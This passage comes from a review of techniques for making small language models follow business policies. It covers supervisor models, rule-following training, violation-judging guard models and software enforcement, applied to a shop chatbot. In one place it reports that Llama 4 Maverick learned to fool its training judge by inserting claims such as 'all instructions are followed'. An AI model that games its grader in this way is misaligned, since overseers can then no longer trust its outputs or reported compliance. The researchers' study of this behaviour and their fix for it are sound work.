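PolicyGuide, which Kang and colleagues designed, keeps track of every open request in a conversation. For example, a customer who asks for a refund and then, halfway through, wants to change a delivery address has two open requests, each at its own point in the policy. A language model converts the policy into a graph in advance, and people check the result. Before the agent answers each message, a second model reads the conversation, finds the first unfinished step for each request and sends the agent instructions for what to do next. If the agent tries to change a record too early, the software blocks the first attempt and requests a correction from the second model.

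The table shows the share of τ²-bench tasks in which an agent succeeded on all four attempts.

| Agent | Tasks | Alone | With PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Airline | 46.0% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Retail | 59.6% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Phone support | 19.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Airline | 72.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Airline | 48.0% | 68.0% |

The gain is largest in phone support, where the policy most often requires steps in a fixed order. The small gain in retail could be due to chance. Because τ²-bench mainly scores the final result, Kang and colleagues also checked the order of the steps in 160 attempts at phone support tasks. GPT-5.4 reached the right result by the right procedure in 17.5% of attempts without PolicyGuide and 56.2% with it.

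The second model was essential. With the same graph in GPT-5.4's own prompt and no second model, success on all four attempts fell from 57.5% to 35.0% on a set of 40 retail tasks. On 40 phone support tasks, it rose only from 25.0% to 32.5%, compared with 67.5% for the full method. A second model given the plain policy text instead of the graph reached only 35.0% on the phone support tasks. Showing Kawada's ledger to Qwen3 8B without any repair also slightly lowered its accuracy.

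PolicyGuide has not been tested with a small agent. In every experiment, the supervisor was the same frontier model as the agent, and its guidance cost about $0.40 per conversation. A business that chose a small model to save money could spend more on the supervisor than on the assistant. Kang and colleagues suggest smaller supervisors as a possibility but didn't try any.

### Training on rules

Training is the only one of these remedies that changes the model itself, so it could help with failures that remain when the rule is in plain view. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Llama 4 Maverick, a very large open model, in three stages:

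1. A model learned from experts' examples to write a rubric for each request, which is a checklist of everything a good reply must do.
2. A second model learned from human verdicts to judge replies against such rubrics.
3. Maverick practised on many requests and received a reward only when the judge found that its reply met every item.

On a benchmark of 1,645 conversations with rubrics written entirely by experts, Maverick's all-rules accuracy rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. It improved most on rules in the system prompt, from 42.4% to 51.5%.

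Early in training, Maverick also learned to mislead the judge by adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies. The researchers stopped this by adding two items to every rubric, one against such remarks and one against unfinished replies. Rewarding replies for each rubric item they met gave an average accuracy of only 53.6%. The model trained this way was better at rules from earlier in a conversation (64.4% against 56.4%), but on complex single requests it was worse than the untrained model.

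In *RECAST*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on requests that each contained many more rules. They took existing answers and looked for rules the answers already obeyed, such as a length or a level of formality. They then added those rules to the requests, had several models answer the longer requests and kept the best answer to each, which produced 30,000 training examples. A second round of training rewarded the small models for the share of rules they obeyed.

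The test has four levels, with more rules at each. The table shows all-rules accuracy.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard version | 15.5% | 8.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with RECAST | 17.0% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, standard version | 18.5% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained with RECAST | 16.5% | 12.5% | 4.5% | 7.0% |
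| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.5% | 10.5% | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.0% | 19.0% | 13.0% | 13.5% |

At the higher levels, the trained small models beat Llama 3.3 70B and roughly matched GPT-4o. But at level 4 they still broke at least one rule in over 90% of replies, and a difference of a few points there may reflect fewer than ten replies. Guo and colleagues emphasise average scores, about 32% for the trained models, which are higher because they combine all-rules accuracy with separate scores for easier subsets of the rules.

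*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports the largest gain for a small model. Training on about 900 examples with expert-written rubrics raised Qwen3 4B's per-rule accuracy from 57.9% to 73.4% on new requests from the same collection. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored 73.9% without this training.

### Whether the gains carry over

A developer won't have trained the model on the shop's own rules, so training helps the shop only if the model also gets better at unfamiliar ones. Training raised Qwen3 4B's score on the part of MultiChallenge that measures retention from 23.6% to 45.7%, and its score on AdvancedIF's system prompt rules by 12.4 points. Small models' poor retention is therefore at least partly due to their training, although this one still failed more than half of the retention tests.

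Other results are less consistent. Guo and colleagues built their examples from an existing training set, so the fairest comparison is with models trained on that set. On FollowBench, a test by other researchers, the new examples and the second round of training together added about 6 points for both small models. On IFEval, they added 3.5 points for Llama and almost nothing for Qwen. Maverick gained 2.9 points on MultiChallenge. Pyatkin and colleagues' model did worse even within one kind of rule when the numbers were outside its training range.

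All of these tests measure only written replies. A model that has learned to follow more of the rules in a list may still issue a refund too early. In AgentIF, the two specially trained small models did worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B.

It is also unclear whether training helps small models more than large ones. Qwen3 4B gained 15.5 points and Maverick 6.7, but on different tests and with different training. Comparing a trained small model with an untrained large one shows what a company could get for its money, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the large model might improve just as much with the same training. *ImpRIF* (2026), which trains models on requirements that take several steps to work out, reports substantial gains over other models of the same size and some wins over larger ones, but no one has systematically tested its method on larger models.

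### A second model as checker

A small model might be good at judging whether a rule was broken even if it is poor at following rules, because a judge only has to recognise a breach, while an assistant has to write a reply that avoids one. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* with about 60,000 pairs, each made up of one rule and a record of what an agent did on a website. For each pair, the judge has to decide whether the agent broke the rule.

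Without special training, most small models did badly. Llama 3.1 8B was right 66.5% of the time and Qwen3 4B 69.0%, when answering "no violation" every time would have scored about 58%. After training on the task, the Qwen model, now called PolicyGuard-4B, was right 90.1% of the time. That is level with Llama 3.3 70B (90.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (89.8%), and it took a fraction of the time. When the researchers left one of the five types of website out of the training, accuracy on that type still averaged 90.8%. (They used a different division of the data for this, on which accuracy for familiar websites was 93.3%.)

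These top scores may be near the limit of what the test can measure. A larger model supplied most of the answers the test counts as correct, and people who rechecked 287 of them agreed with 89.8%.

An accuracy of 90% is also less useful than it sounds when breaches are rare. Suppose the shop's assistant breaks a rule in 50 of 1,000 replies, and the judge is right about 90% of the faulty replies and 90% of the others. It catches 45 breaches and raises 95 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are correct is:

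$$\frac{45}{45+95}\approx 32\%$$

In a live test, Wen and colleagues let PolicyGuard-4B stop an agent's actions before they took effect. The share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule rose only from 10.2% to 16.3%. These percentages would fit a rise from 5 to 8 tasks out of 49, so the test may have been very small. The main difference from PolicyGuide is that stopping a forbidden action doesn't tell the agent what to do instead.

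PolicyGuard-4B judges one rule at a time. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that receive a complete policy and must name exactly the rules that a chatbot broke. It has policies for 1,000 conversations at three levels of difficulty. Policies at the first level have about 16 independent rules. Those at the second have about 29, including exceptions that cancel other rules and conditions that make them stricter. The third level rewrites the policy around invented concepts, and no model named exactly the right rules in more than 14% of those cases.

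The researchers also tried asking about one rule at a time, together with the other rules that affect it. The table shows how often the final list was exactly right at the first two levels. The last two models can't produce a list, so they could only be asked about one rule at a time.

| Judge | Whole policy, independent rules | Whole policy, dependent rules | One at a time, independent rules | One at a time, dependent rules |
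|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 46.5% | 42.3% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 36.8% | 2.3% | 37.5% | 28.4% |
| FlexGuard 8B | – | – | 26.7% | 6.2% |
| DynaGuard 8B | – | – | 6.5% | 0.0% |

When rules depended on each other, asking about them one at a time helped the 20-billion-parameter judge far more than it helped GPT-5.5. A single mistake about any of the 29 rules makes the whole list count as wrong, so if mistakes were independent, the 28.4% in the table would correspond to about 96% accuracy per rule. But the method needs 29 questions instead of one, and someone has to work out beforehand which rules affect each other. The two 8-billion-parameter judges did poorly even with that help.

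Asking a small model to revise its answer after a check can make it follow its rules less often. Guo and colleagues tested Divide-Verify-Refine, a method that splits a request into single rules, checks each with a program and asks the model to revise its answer. Averaged over their four levels, Llama 3.1 8B obeyed all the program-checked rules in 11.4% of replies on its own and in 7.0% with this method. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 10.6% to 6.5%. One possible reason is that a small model breaks one rule while fixing another.

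### Dividing up the shop's rules

The shop can now decide what to leave to its small model. Software is the safest place to enforce a rule, as long as a program can tell whether the rule applies and what it requires.

| Rule | In software | In the prompt for the current step | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity check | The order tool stays locked until the number and postcode match | At the start: ask for both | Asking politely |
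| 2. Refunds over £50 | The refund tool refuses and sends the request to a manager | Once the price is known: a manager will decide, so promise nothing | Making no promise |
| 3. 60 words | Count the words and request one shorter version | In every prompt: use at most 54 words | Fitting the answer in |
| 4. "No problem" | Search for the phrase, in capitals or not, and request a new version | In every prompt | Choosing other words |
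| 5. Robin's persona | – | In every prompt | The tone |
| 6. Closing question | Add it to each reply | – | Nothing |

The closing question has six words, which is why the prompt allows the model 54 and not 60.

The refund tool should take the price from the order and add up all refunds on it. If it relied on amounts the model entered, the model could split an £80 refund into two of £40. PolicyGuard-4B often missed cumulative breaches like this, which a program can catch with one addition.

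A locked tool can't stop the assistant from writing "you'll have your £80 back tomorrow". The shop depends on the model to avoid such promises, so the prompt should mention the manager when the price appears. This is also the best place to use a small judge model, which would check only whether a reply promises a refund. The shop only needs to run this check in conversations about large refunds, where breaches are more likely. If 30% of those replies contained a promise, a judge with 90% accuracy would be right in about four out of five alarms, rather than one in three.

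The word limit needs more care because software can detect a long reply, but the model has to shorten it. RECAST's results suggest avoiding many rounds of revision, and cutting the text off at 60 words could remove a fact the customer needs. If the model's first attempt to shorten the reply fails, sending the long reply or passing the conversation to a colleague would be better. The program also needs to include any exceptions the owner wants, such as longer replies for customers who use screen readers.

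Even a modest transfer to software makes a clear difference. If a model obeys each of the six rules 95% of the time, independently, it obeys all of them in 74% of replies. If software fully secures rules 1, 4 and 6, the same model has three left:

$$0.95^3 \approx 86\%$$

The true figure may be higher, because models usually obey each rule more often when they have fewer to follow.

Training is the last option to try for a shop this size. It would make most sense for the persona and the wording of refund replies, which software can't guarantee, but Qwen3 4B's improvement relied on 900 expert-written examples, and producing those would be a lot of work for one small business. An easier first step is to test the assistant with an order lookup that fails and a customer who won't give a postcode. With JourneyBench's static prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did much worse in such conversations than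 when everything went smoothly.
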